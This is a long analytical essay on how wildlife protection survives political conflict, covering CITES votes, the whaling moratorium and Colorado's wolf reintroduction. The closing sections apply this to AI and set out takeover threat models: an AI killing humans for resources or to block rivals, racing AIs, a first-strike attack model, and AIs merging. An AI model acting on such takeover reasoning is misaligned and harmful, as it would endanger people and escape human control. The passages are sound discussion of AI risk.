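| Let Namibia sell its ivory stocks | 22 | 81 | 14 | 21% |
| Move the oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I | 110 | 22 | 6 | 83% |
| Put all freshwater eels of the genus *Anguilla* on Appendix II | 35 | 100 | 8 | 26% |
| Put the striped hyena on Appendix I | 75 | 47 | 13 | 61% |

Japan opposed both proposals, but most members voted to protect the shark and not the eels. This may be largely because protecting the shark threatened less business. Fishing rules in most oceans already forbade crews to keep whitetips, so a trade ban would cost them little. Eels are a large business, especially in East Asia, where farms raise young eels caught in the wild. The European eel was already on Appendix II, and the EU wanted to add the other species because inspectors can't easily tell young eels of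 different species apart. Opponents replied that some of those species were healthy and that rapid tests could identify them. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states, so if it cast all 27 votes for its own proposal, only eight came from other members.

Tajikistan's proposal on the striped hyena won a majority but fell short of the two-thirds it needed. It got 75 of the 122 votes for or against, seven too few. If all 13 abstainers had voted for it, it would still have failed, with 88 of 135 votes, or 65%. But it would have passed if ten of its opponents had abstained.

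The EU, Britain, Tanzania and Zambia opposed the hyena proposal on the grounds that the species did not meet the scientific criteria for Appendix I, not to defend a trade in hyenas. Some of the evidence of its decline had appeared only in Russian, and several delegations later suggested that not everyone had looked at it. Five days after the vote, Tajikistan asked the full conference to reopen the debate, which required the support of only a third of those voting. It then proposed Appendix II, and the conference accepted this by consensus. The supporters had settled for what their opponents would accept, though a record of the final decision alone would suggest that everyone agreed. Supporters of protecting a Chilean tarantula similarly succeeded by dropping 14 lookalike species from their proposal.

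### Does trade pay for conservation?

Namibia has about 46 tons of ivory in storage, according to the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, and promised to spend the proceeds from selling it on conservation. It argues that poor countries bear the cost of protecting elephants. Elephants trample crops and sometimes kill people. If villagers and governments earn money from elephants, they have a reason to tolerate them and to report poachers. Supporters in Samarkand asked that conservation success feel like "partnership" and not "punishment", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

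The argument has changed little in decades. In *Mammoth Victory For Elephant Conservation At CITES*, a spokesman for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, cited the southern African herds as evidence that commerce "rewards good stewardship". At least ten African countries had stable elephant populations when CITES members voted for the ban in 1989.

Kenya, Senegal and the EU, among others, replied that a legal market revives demand and makes illegal ivory easier to sell, since buyers can't tell it from legal ivory. Poachers would kill elephants in countries with weaker policing, they argued, so Namibia would earn the money while others lost their herds. Mongabay's *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit* (2019) reported that when Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe tried to reopen the trade that year, other African countries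 blamed the earlier sales for a "poaching frenzy". That proposal lost by 101 votes to 23, so support for selling ivory has hardly changed since.

Researchers disagree about whether the 2008 sale had this effect. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar (2016) compared poaching before and after the sale and estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about two-thirds. Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn, statisticians who had worked on the same monitoring data, disputed the analysis. Chinese incomes were rising quickly in those years, which could have increased demand even without the sale. The opponents' fear is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

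Members do sometimes loosen trade limits when a species recovers. At the same conference they let Kazakhstan resume exports from its saiga, an antelope whose numbers there had grown from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly four million. Mongolia objected that this would endanger its own small herds, and Kazakhstan accepted extra safeguards to win over the EU, Britain and the United States.

Both sides of the ivory dispute say they are protecting elephants, and both have money at stake, since Kenya sells safaris, so this isn't simply a case of people who value wildlife defeating people who don't. The southern African argument also depends on elephants being useful, which gives people a reason to keep them only as long as somebody wants to buy what the animals produce.

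### The whaling moratorium

The whaling countries themselves set up the first lasting system for protecting whales. In 1946, fifteen governments signed a convention whose stated purpose included "the orderly development of the whaling industry". It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits. For years the limits were far too high, and IWC members hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

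In 1972 the UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the IWC rejected it. Changing the IWC's catch limits required three-quarters of the yes and no votes, and too many members still hunted whales or sympathised with those who did. But any country could join, even if it had never caught a whale. Campaigners and governments opposed to whaling encouraged other countries to join, and the membership more than doubled in the few years before 1982. The Seychelles, which joined in 1979, appointed the nature writer Lyall Watson to represent it.

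On 23 July 1982, in Brighton, the IWC adopted a proposal from the Seychelles to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority, so it would have failed if two of the 25 had switched sides. Many more than two of them were recent recruits, and without them the moratorium would almost certainly not have passed that year.

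The supporters had made concessions. The moratorium exempted subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, and the IWC promised to review it by 1990. Several of the governments that voted for it had already given up whaling, often because too few whales remained to make it profitable, so they were asking others to make a sacrifice they no longer had to make themselves.

A member that objected in time was not bound by the decision. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of countries that undermined the IWC, and Japanese boats caught a lot of fish in American waters. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988, because the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights. Japan lost those rights within a few years anyway, as American boats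 took over the catch.

Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the IWC in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan kept killing whales under a clause allowing whaling for scientific research, and sold the meat. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the programme did not qualify.

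Japan recruited members too. From the 1990s, several Caribbean, Pacific and West African states that received Japanese fisheries aid joined the IWC and voted with Japan. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, acknowledged in a television interview that Japan used development aid to win support. Critics called this vote-buying, though some of these states had their own reasons to defend the use of marine animals for food. In 2006 Japan's side won a 33 to 32 vote for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the moratorium also requires a three-quarters majority.

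Meanwhile, the reasons for the moratorium had shifted. In 1982 many governments defended it by arguing that nobody knew how many whales were left. The IWC's scientists then developed a formula for setting safe catch limits, and the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the IWC kept putting off adopting it. The IWC accepted the formula in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. By then a large group of members, including Australia and Britain, opposed killing whales for profit even where the species could withstand it. Their opposition is better evidence that people value animals for their own sake than anything in the ivory dispute.

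In September 2018 Japan asked the IWC to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. In December it announced it would leave, and it resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019. But it now hunts only in its own waters and has given up the Antarctic, where its opponents had most wanted it to stop.

### Is a treaty closer to a choice by humanity?

Nearly every state in the world has chosen to join CITES, whereas only Americans elected the Congress that passed the Endangered Species Act. If any decision about wildlife belongs to humanity as a whole, a CITES listing seems a better candidate than a national law.

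But the members are governments, and their vote count is a poor measure of how many people support a proposal. Monaco, with fewer than 40,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India. The 110 votes for the whitetip shark proposal came from fewer than 60% of the members, and China, which has about a sixth of the world's population, spoke against it. After a secret ballot, most citizens can't find out how their government voted unless it tells them. Britain and the United States disclosed how they had voted on rhino horn in Samarkand, according to Save the Rhino's *Update on Namibia’s Proposals on Rhino Horn*.

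A government's vote also hides disagreement at home. A Kenyan farmer who has lost maize to elephants may agree with Namibia, but Kenya votes against it. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reports strong resistance in Samarkand to proposals that would have given livelihoods and local communities a formal place in the treaty's work.

The right to opt out counts both for and against treating a listing as a common choice. Because a government can enter a reservation or leave, those that remain bound have at least accepted the rule, whereas an Oregon logger can't opt out of protections for the spotted owl. But a group whose members can each exempt themselves from a decision is less plausibly a single agent than a state, whose courts can make the losers obey. CITES members can recommend suspending wildlife trade with a country that ignores the rules, but this works only if other countries suspend trade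 too. Japan accepted the whaling moratorium only after the United States threatened its fishing rights.

A treaty involves more people than a national law does, but it binds them more loosely. Nearly every government has joined CITES, but they still vote on whether to protect each species.

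## How people who value wildlife bind those who do not

A Colorado rancher cannot opt out of a state wildlife law, just as an Oregon logger cannot opt out of a federal one. In November 2020, Coloradans approved Proposition 114, which ordered the state wildlife agency to bring back the gray wolf. Hunters and trappers had wiped out the species there in the early twentieth century. The vote was 1,590,299 to 1,533,313, according to the Colorado Secretary of State, or 50.9% to 49.1%.

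The agency had to release the wolves west of the continental divide, on the Western Slope. Most voters live east of it, in the cities along the Front Range, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that eight counties there cast nearly three-quarters of the yes votes. In the twenty counties mostly west of the divide, about 62% voted no, but those counties cast only 11% of the state's votes.

The Western Slope was divided. Five of its counties voted yes, including those around the ski resorts of Aspen and Telluride. The region cast about 126,000 yes votes, more than twice the statewide margin, so the measure would have failed without them. *Socio-ecological drivers of public conservation voting* (2021), a study led by the ecologist Mark Ditmer, examined factors associated with support. According to a summary in The Journal, a local newspaper, older people, elk hunters and people who lived nearer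 the state's only wolf pack tended to vote no. Ballots are secret, so the study inferred this from how places voted.

Support had seemed much broader a year earlier. *Public perspectives and media reporting of wolf reintroduction in Colorado* describes a 2019 survey in which 84% of Coloradans said they would vote for reintroduction, including 80% of those on the Western Slope. The sample may not have represented voters, or many people may have liked the idea of wolves until opponents told them about the drawbacks.

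### Strong feelings and traded votes

A referendum counts each vote equally, however much the voter cares. In Colorado's vote on reintroducing wolves, the vote of a Denver resident who vaguely liked wolves cancelled out that of a rancher who expected to lose calves. Elected politicians have more reason to notice strong feelings. A senator who won by two points may worry more about the 5% of voters who will change their vote over a forest than about the 60% who mildly disagree with that 5% and will have forgotten the issue by the next election.

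Legislators can also trade votes, a practice James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A minority that cares intensely about one bill can pass it by supporting other bills that matter more to its colleagues. In 1978 Representative Phillip Burton of California put more than a hundred parks, rivers, trails and historic sites into a single bill, which critics called "park barrel" politics. Members who cared little about a Californian valley had a reason to vote for the bill because it also included something for their own districts.

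Suppose ten legislators are deciding whether to protect a forest, and six votes are enough. Three advocates would each gain 10 units from protection, and the other seven would each lose 2. Protection would bring total gains of 30 and total losses of 14, yet it fails by seven votes to three. The advocates can win the three extra votes they need by giving three colleagues something each values at slightly more than 2, such as support for a bridge. If the advocates lose as much by granting these favours as the recipients gain, they give up a little over 6 and keep nearly 24. The remaining four legislators each lose 2 and get nothing in return.

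Vote trading can also pass a bill that does more harm than good. If the seven lost 5 each, their losses would total 35, more than the advocates' gain of 30. But the advocates could win three votes by giving up only about 15 in return, so they would still gain overall.

Opponents can make offers too. In the original example, the four legislators left out of the deal stand to lose 8 between them and need to win back only one vote, so they could offer up to 8 to any of the three who switched. To rule this out, the advocates would have to give those three 10 each, which uses up their entire gain. Giving all seven opponents 2 each would take only 14, and nobody would then have a reason to make a counter-offer. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder worked out the general case in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996). This may be partly why Burton's bill had something for so many districts.

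### Getting people who care a little to act

Most people who like wild animals do nothing to protect them. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that saving a forest is worth $10 to each of a million people, while logging it is worth $2 million to one company. The public has five times as much at stake, but the company is willing to spend $500,000 on lobbying. A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign to save the forest loses $20 and hardly changes the campaign's chances. She will also enjoy the forest if other people pay to save it, so she has a reason to leave it to them.

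Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by compelling people to pay, as some unions do, or by offering benefits that only members get. The Sierra Club, for example, offered mountain trips and a magazine. Wealthy patrons can also solve the problem, because someone who gives a million dollars can see what it buys. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Jack Walker (1983) surveyed lobbying groups and found that most citizens' groups had started with outside money, often from foundations or rich individuals. But Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why many people give to wildlife charities and want nothing in return. Some presumably give because they think it is right.

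On Olson's account, ranchers should organise more easily than wolf lovers, since each has more to lose. Colorado's record is mixed. The Colorado Sun reports that the wolf measure faced no cohesive opposition campaign in 2020. A group called Colorado Advocates for Smart Wolf Policy later tried to get a measure to end the releases on the 2026 ballot, but its 400 volunteers collected just over 25,000 of the roughly 125,000 signatures it needed. Summit Daily's *Initiative seeking to stop Colorado wolf releases fails to collect enough signatures* reports that the group had raised $38,897, and that hiring a firm to collect the signatures would have cost about a million dollars. Agricultural groups and county commissioners from the north-west had asked the group to reconsider because it hadn't consulted the people most affected.

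Opponents of wildlife measures were better organised in 2024, when Coloradans rejected a ban on hunting mountain lions. They won despite raising less than the campaign for the ban, $1.9 million against $2.8 million. Both campaigns relied on large donations from outside Colorado. A state senator thought the troubled start of the wolf programme had made urban voters listen to rural ones.

### Allies with other motives

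The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) described a common kind of political alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

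The Northern Pacific Railroad supported protecting Yellowstone because it expected to profit. Commercial interests also helped in 2008, when Congress extended the Lacey Act, an American wildlife trade law, to illegally logged timber. Environmental groups wanted to protect forests abroad, and American timber companies wanted relief from cheap illegal competitors. Such an alliance lasts only as long as both sides benefit. If illegal timber stopped competing with their own, the companies would have little reason to keep lobbying.

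In 2026 some Colorado hunters joined wildlife advocates in opposing an amendment to the state constitution that a hunting group had proposed. The amendment would have created a right to hunt and fish and made hunting the "preferred means" of managing wildlife. It needed 55% of the vote and would have headed off future measures like the lion-hunting ban, according to KUNC's *Colorado voters will decide whether to cap income tax rate* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Some Colorado hunters oppose right to hunt, fish proposal, group says* (2026) describes a group of hunters and anglers who feared it would bring back leghold traps, baiting bears with human food and other banned methods. Voters rejected the amendment in November, and Culbertson (2026) celebrated the result on behalf of the advocacy group Wildlife for All in *Colorado Voters Reject Amendment 83*.

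Two of the hunters in this alliance seem to have valued wildlife as well as hunting. One had publicly supported bringing back wolves, and the other had worked with Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group.

### Who may go to court

People who have been outvoted may still be able to sue, if the courts will hear the case. In the 1960s the US Forest Service approved Walt Disney's plan for a large ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club sued, citing its special interest in protecting such places, but did not claim that the resort would harm its members. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled four to three that this interest did not entitle the club to sue. The Court accepted that spoiling a landscape could count as an injury, but required whoever sued to be among the injured.

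Christopher Stone, a law professor, hurried an article into print while the case was pending. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) he proposed that natural objects should have legal rights of their own. He pointed out that companies and infants can't speak in court either, and that lawyers and guardians speak for them. In his view a thing fully holds legal rights if it meets three conditions:

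1. Someone can bring a case on its behalf.
2. The court takes injury to the thing itself into account.
3. Any remedy benefits the thing itself.

If a company poisons a river and a farmer downstream sues, the court counts the farmer's losses and orders the company to pay the farmer. Under Stone's proposal, a guardian could sue on the river's behalf, and the damages would go towards cleaning it up.

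Justice William Douglas cited the article in his dissent and argued that people who knew the valley well should be able to sue in its name. The majority did not adopt this view, and American courts have mostly followed the majority. The Sierra Club amended its complaint to say that its members used Mineral King, and the case continued. The lawsuit delayed the project long enough for the valley's defenders to win in Congress. In 1978 Burton's bill added the valley to Sequoia National Park, and Disney never built the resort.

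Advocates who care about an animal for its own sake usually have to base a lawsuit on their own interest in seeing it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two women had travelled abroad to see the habitats of endangered animals and said they hoped to return. The Supreme Court found this too vague to let them sue because they had no definite plans to go, although having such plans would not have meant they cared more about the animals.

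Some other countries have come closer to Stone's proposal. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two guardians. The government nominates one and the Māori tribes of the river nominate the other. But the law also settled a claim that Māori had pursued for more than a century, so the river got its guardians partly because people were fighting for their own rights.

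Once a court accepts a case, it no longer matters how many people agree with the plaintiff. In *TVA v. Hill*, a handful of people, including a law student and his teacher, delayed a federal dam.

### Choosing where to fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a fight depends on how many bystanders join in, so the losing side has reason to draw more of them in. Colorado's wildlife commission passed a resolution against releasing wolves in 2016. Wolf advocates then put the question to a statewide vote, in which Denver had far more voters than the ranching counties.

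Opponents of the releases have since tried several other forums.

| Forum | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State wildlife commission | Opponents asked it in 2024 to pause the releases | It refused |
| State legislature | Western Slope members from both parties proposed a ban on that winter's releases in August 2025 | The ban came out of the bill, which only redirected money |
| Ballot | Smart Wolf Policy filed two measures to end the releases | Neither reached voters in 2026 |
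| Federal government | The Fish and Wildlife Service ordered the state in October 2025 to stop importing Canadian wolves | The state released no wolves that winter |

The federal order did the most damage. Colorado had released 10 wolves from Oregon in December 2023 and 15 from British Columbia in January 2025, and wanted more from Canada. KUNC's *Wolf reintroduction at pivotal moment, says Colorado Parks and Wildlife* (2026) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service said the federal rule under which Colorado manages its wolves did not cover Canadian animals. In December 2025 the service also threatened to take over the programme. CPR News' *Colorado won’t release wolves this winter* (2026) describes the search for another source. Idaho, Montana and Wyoming had been refusing for years, Washington's wildlife commission also refused, and the Colville tribes in Washington withdrew because tribes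 in Colorado objected. The majority of Coloradans who could bind the Western Slope had no power over Wyoming or the federal government.

People tend to favor whichever forum they expect to decide their way. KJZZ's *Trump administration asks AZ, NM, CO to potentially drop state-level protections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins asked Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado to reconsider their protections for wolves. She asked Idaho, Wyoming and Montana, which allow wolf hunting, to keep their policies. CBS News' *Colorado Republicans oppose suspension of chronic wolf depredation directive* reports that the Republican leader in Colorado's House wanted power returned to rural residents, whom he described as the people living with the consequences. Wolf advocates appeal to the statewide vote. But after voters rejected a ban on mountain lion hunting in 2024, some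 of its supporters said the wildlife agency should reform the rules itself.

### Why repeal is difficult

The procedures that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to remove. Proposition 114 is an ordinary state law, so Colorado's legislature could repeal it by a simple majority. But the governor, environmental groups and Front Range legislators objected even to a ban on releasing wolves for one winter. Smart Wolf Policy failed to collect enough signatures for a ballot measure to end reintroduction and started again a few weeks later, according to The Aspen Times' *Citizen group breathes second life into ballot initiative*. Ballotpedia's *Colorado End Gray Wolf Reintroduction Initiative (2026)* confirms that the measure was not on the November ballot.

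Its organiser had wanted a popular vote because he thought nothing else could end the releases permanently. He might have lost it, because most Colorado voters still supported reintroduction in recent polls mentioned in Outdoor Life's *More Than Half of Colorado’s Reintroduced Wolves Are Dead*. Western Watersheds Project's *Attacking wolves has become the third rail of Colorado politics* (2026) claims that opposing wolves now makes candidates lose elections, but the group helped to run the 2020 campaign and has an interest in saying so.

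Repeal matters more for some protections than for others, because some losses are permanent. People who want to log an old forest can lose a vote and try again next year, but if they win once and cut it down, its defenders can't get it back for centuries. Suppose a protection has a 2% chance of being reversed each year, independent of other years. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the yearly chance of reversal is 0.5%, its chance of surviving is about 78%. Making a law even slightly harder to repeal can therefore greatly improve the chance that a forest stays protected over decades.

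Reintroducing a species can put its advocates in the stronger position. Wolves were already breeding in Colorado by the time opponents organised, and their proposed ballot measure would have stopped new releases but left the existing wolves in place. Even without a repeal, the wolves could still die out, and by April 2026, 13 of the 25 wolves the state had released were dead.

### When division helps

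Whether a forest is more likely to survive with one actor in charge or with several depends on the rule for combining their decisions. Suppose ten actors share a forest, and each independently favours protecting it with probability 0.9. Under open access, any one of them can destroy it, so it survives only if all ten refrain, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

If six votes bind everyone, the forest survives whenever at least six of the ten favour protection, which has a binomial probability of about 0.998. The actors have the same opinions in both cases, but the forest is almost certain to survive under majority rule and will probably be destroyed under open access.

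Suppose instead that any of the ten actors can veto destruction, but each has only a 0.1 probability of using the veto. The forest is lost only if nobody uses it, so the forest survives with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, even though on average only one of the ten wants to protect it.

The table below applies each rule to actors who are mostly in favour of protection, evenly split or mostly against it.

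| Chance that each actor favours protection | One actor decides | Open access | Six of ten votes bind everyone | Anyone can veto destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.998 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |

Compared with leaving the forest to a single actor, dividing control among several always puts it at more risk under open access, where any of them can destroy it, and always protects it better when any of them can veto destruction. Under majority rule, dividing control helps only if each actor is fairly likely to favour protection. If protection needs six votes out of ten, that probability must be above about 0.58 for the forest to be safer than it would be with one actor chosen at random.

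If the default is no protection and changing it requires everyone's consent, any actor can block protection. With ten actors who each independently consent with probability 0.9, the probability that protection passes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. CITES members avoid this veto by requiring only two-thirds of the votes. If seven of the ten votes are enough, the probability rises to about 0.99.

These numbers depend on the actors deciding independently. If all ten always think alike, they count as one actor, and the forest survives with probability 0.9 or 0.1 under every rule. The advantage of a veto and the danger of open access then both disappear. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Under open access, someone who sees the neighbours cutting trees may also decide there is no point in holding back, so 0.35 is probably too optimistic.

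But people who share a forest can restrict its use themselves. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages in Switzerland and Japan that managed shared forests and pastures for centuries. The villagers made their own rules, watched for people breaking them and fined those who did.

### What protection requires

Four conditions follow from these mechanisms and calculations. They apply when several actors with different aims could each destroy the thing.

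1. Somebody cares enough to act. This need not be a majority. One person may be enough where anyone can veto destruction, while under majority rule a minority has to persuade or trade.
2. A rule binds those who disagree.
3. Somebody enforces the rule. Otherwise the actors are back under open access, whatever the law says.
4. The losers will bear the cost. They must find it easier to live with the rule than to break it, repeal it or get round it.

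The last condition can be met unfairly. Losers may give up a great deal because they are too weak to resist, as the villagers around the Dominican magnolia reserve did at first. If they are stronger, advocates usually have to reduce the losses or share them. Proposition 114, whose text Delta County reproduces with its results, required the state to compensate owners for livestock that wolves killed and forbade the wildlife commission to restrict how private landowners used their land, water or other resources. San Francisco's leaders, by contrast, were unwilling to pay $20 million more for their water to spare Hetch Hetchy.

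It isn't clear whether Colorado meets the fourth condition. By August 2025 wolves had killed at least 65 domestic animals, according to a study by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that Outdoor Life cites. The study estimates that the programme has cost about $2 million a year since 2021, against an original forecast of $800,000. Taxpayers across the state pay for most of this, including the compensation. But ranchers still have to find a dead calf and prove that a wolf killed it before they are compensated.

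Colorado also tries to keep ranchers' losses tolerable by killing some wolves that repeatedly attack livestock. Under a state directive, officials would consider this after three confirmed attacks within 30 days if the owner had tried other methods. Colorado Parks and Wildlife suspended the directive on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *Colorado Parks and Wildlife suspends wolf depredation policy* (2026) reports that only 61% of adult wolves had survived the previous year, compared with a typical rate of 75%. At least 45 wolves remained, 20 of them pups. Conservation groups welcomed the decision, but Republican legislators objected that rural communities had already borne too much. KUNC's *2 of Colorado's wolf packs are showing potential signs* (2026) reports that the agency can still kill a wolf if it considers this absolutely necessary, and that it plans to issue new guidance by the end of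 March 2027.

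## The inference from human politics to AI

According to the reply to Musk, the lesson of human politics is that AI would show similar restraint only if AI interests are plural, some of them value humans, and those that do can bind the rest. The "only if" is too strong, as the cases of protection by single rulers suggested, because one AI that held all the power and valued humans would be enough. If people knew that a particular AI valued them and always would, adding nine others would not make them safer.

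Plurality matters because nobody can know this about any one AI. But plurality is at most a hedge, and hedges work only under some conditions. An investor who spreads her savings over ten companies is safe if one success can make up for nine failures. But if she is liable for their debts and any one failure can bankrupt her, she is safer with a single company.

### How little kindness would be enough

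How much an AI would have to value humans to spare them depends on how much it would give up by doing so. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would kill them without malice. It could burn living things for energy, or take the Sun apart and leave the Earth to freeze. It might also kill people to stop them from building a second AI that could compete with it.

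Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the resources a very powerful AI could get anyway. Sparing people would mostly just delay the AI. Building factories as fast as it could would ruin the climate, and keeping the planet livable might slow it down by something like a month. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move out of its reach in that time, but only a tiny fraction of them.

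Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If sparing humans takes a similarly small share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference could be enough for the AI to spare them. But an AI that slightly preferred humans dead could act on that preference too.

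Conservation has rarely required as little of people as it would of an AI that could save humanity with a billionth of what it owned. Sparing Hetch Hetchy would have cost San Francisco millions of dollars, so the city's decision to flood the valley is weak evidence of what such an AI would do.

In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI might well have at least a very weak preference for sparing people. He pointed to human kindness, by which he meant using some of one's resources to help weaker agents get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they collectively use much more than a millionth of their resources this way. Humans evolved this trait without anyone deliberately selecting for it, whereas AI developers at least train their systems on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly.

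He also suggested thinking of an agent as an economy of subagents and asking what fraction of them are kind, or were kind before they struck a bargain with the others. The more varied an agent's preferences are, the more chances for one of them to be kind. If an AI had a thousand preferences and each independently had a 1% chance of being kind, the chance that none of them was kind would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance could be far higher if the preferences all came from the same source.

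On this picture, a single AI might contain something like the plurality that the reply to Musk requires. The kind part would also have an easier task than a conservationist, because it would need only a tiny share of the AI's resources and would not have to stop loggers who have their own trucks and sawmills.

Soares and Yudkowsky think human kindness came from particular accidents. Humans had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to them or owed them something. They understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position. Yudkowsky listed about ten such factors and concluded that an AI with a different history would almost certainly not end up kind.

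Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. If many separate things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness doesn't depend on one freak event, and other minds will probably have their own influences toward kindness. He did find one difference between humans and AI convincing. Evolution mostly shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that training might remove its kindness. He doubted that this would happen unless kindness was a disadvantage in training.

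In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that picking up minor preferences from one's surroundings looks like a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry. They add that even if an AI acquired a small preference for preserving people, its other preferences would distort that one. The AI would probably want to change the people somewhat first. Or it might care about "people" but count nearly every life form as a person, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

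Christiano thinks this makes helping others sound harder than it is, because most people who tried to help some creatures and saw that the creatures hated it would try something else. In response, Soares changed his view slightly. He said that, given the argument, there was plausibly at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI with more or less random aims would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them, but he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

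A single species that shows kindness is very little evidence either way, and experiments on AI systems may reveal more than theories about evolution do. Neither man finds the situation reassuring. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, though he thinks the most likely cause would be a conflict between AIs rather than an AI that cared nothing for humans.

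### What competition does to the price

An AI with no rivals gives up little by sparing humans, but an AI with rivals can give up much more. Suppose ten AIs of equal size are expanding, each doubles its industry every month, and each permanently keeps whatever share it holds when the expansion ends. If one stops for a month to protect the Earth while the other nine double in size, its share falls from 10% to one part in nineteen, or about 5%. It loses nearly half of what it would have had and saves nobody, because its rivals keep building.

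If all ten AIs stop for the month, each keeps its 10% and together they lose perhaps a billionth of the total. Christiano makes the general point that going a few days faster gains the AIs nothing as a group but can give one of them a much larger share. This is the same open-access problem as in whaling, with the Earth as the resource, and an AI that valued humans would need a rule that bound the others.

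Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. The outcome would then depend on what that AI valued.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of how that could happen. The first powerful AI starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence once it reaches the same stage. The first AI ends up with all the power if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs for its defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days and the second AI is 15 days behind. A defence that takes 10 days is ready on day 25, in time to stop the attack, but one that takes 20 days is ready five days too late.

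In the model, the leader beats even a defender with equally fast methods, because the defender starts late. But the model assumes that the first AI always attacks and that the two can't make a deal.

### Many AIs and no advocate

If several AIs survive and none of them values humans, it is hard to see why having several would help humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a reason. He starts from value fragility, the claim that if a powerful agent pursues its aims to the extreme, the result will be worth very little by the standards of anyone whose aims differ even slightly. He then asks whether this also holds when many agents share power and none of them has the values of the person judging the result.

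In the usual thought experiment, a single AI fills the universe with paperclips because that is its only goal. Carlsmith imagines several AIs dividing the universe and filling their portions with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for a person who doesn't value any of these things.

Carlsmith notes that many people still expect a multipolar future to go better, and he considers three possible reasons. One of the AIs might happen to share your values, but that is a different case from the one he asked about. Rivals might keep each other from pursuing their aims to the extreme, but he couldn't think of a convincing example. Or constant friction between agents might produce something healthier than any of them intended, as happens among species in an ecosystem. He thinks the last idea deserves more work, but he doesn't see why the result would be good for someone with no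 power.

His question is how good the future would be, and survival is a lower standard, since a universe of staples could still contain one planet with people on it. Rivalry sometimes protects weak parties even when the strong don't care about them. Siam stayed independent while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because both preferred a buffer between their empires, though it had to give up territory to each. Rival AIs might likewise agree that none of them may seize the Earth. But an empty planet would be just as good a buffer, and the agreement would last only as long as the rivalry.

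### What would survive a merger

AIs might also stop being rivals. Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, even if someone tried to play them off against each other. Fighting and racing waste resources, so some agreement would usually leave every party better off. Humans often miss such agreements because they can't trust each other's promises. AIs might be able to solve this problem by inspecting each other's code, or by building a common successor and handing their resources over to it.

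In the simplest version, each AI has a utility, a number that rises as the AI gets more of what it wants, and the successor maximises a weighted sum of these numbers. An AI with more power before the deal gets a larger weight. Carlsmith regards this as a prediction about what real agents would do, which needs its own evidence. Nobody has yet seen powerful agents merge their aims in this way.

If AIs merged, a minority's care for humans could survive. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs merge, and only one of them values humans, enough to give up a thousandth of its tenth of the universe to keep them alive. Their survival is then worth a ten-thousandth of the universe to the merged agent. If sparing them takes a billionth of the universe, their survival is worth 100,000 times what the merged agent would give up.

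In a straight vote, the AI that cared would have lost nine to one, but a merger works more like vote trading. The merger would also solve the race problem, because no rival would be left to overtake the AI that waited.

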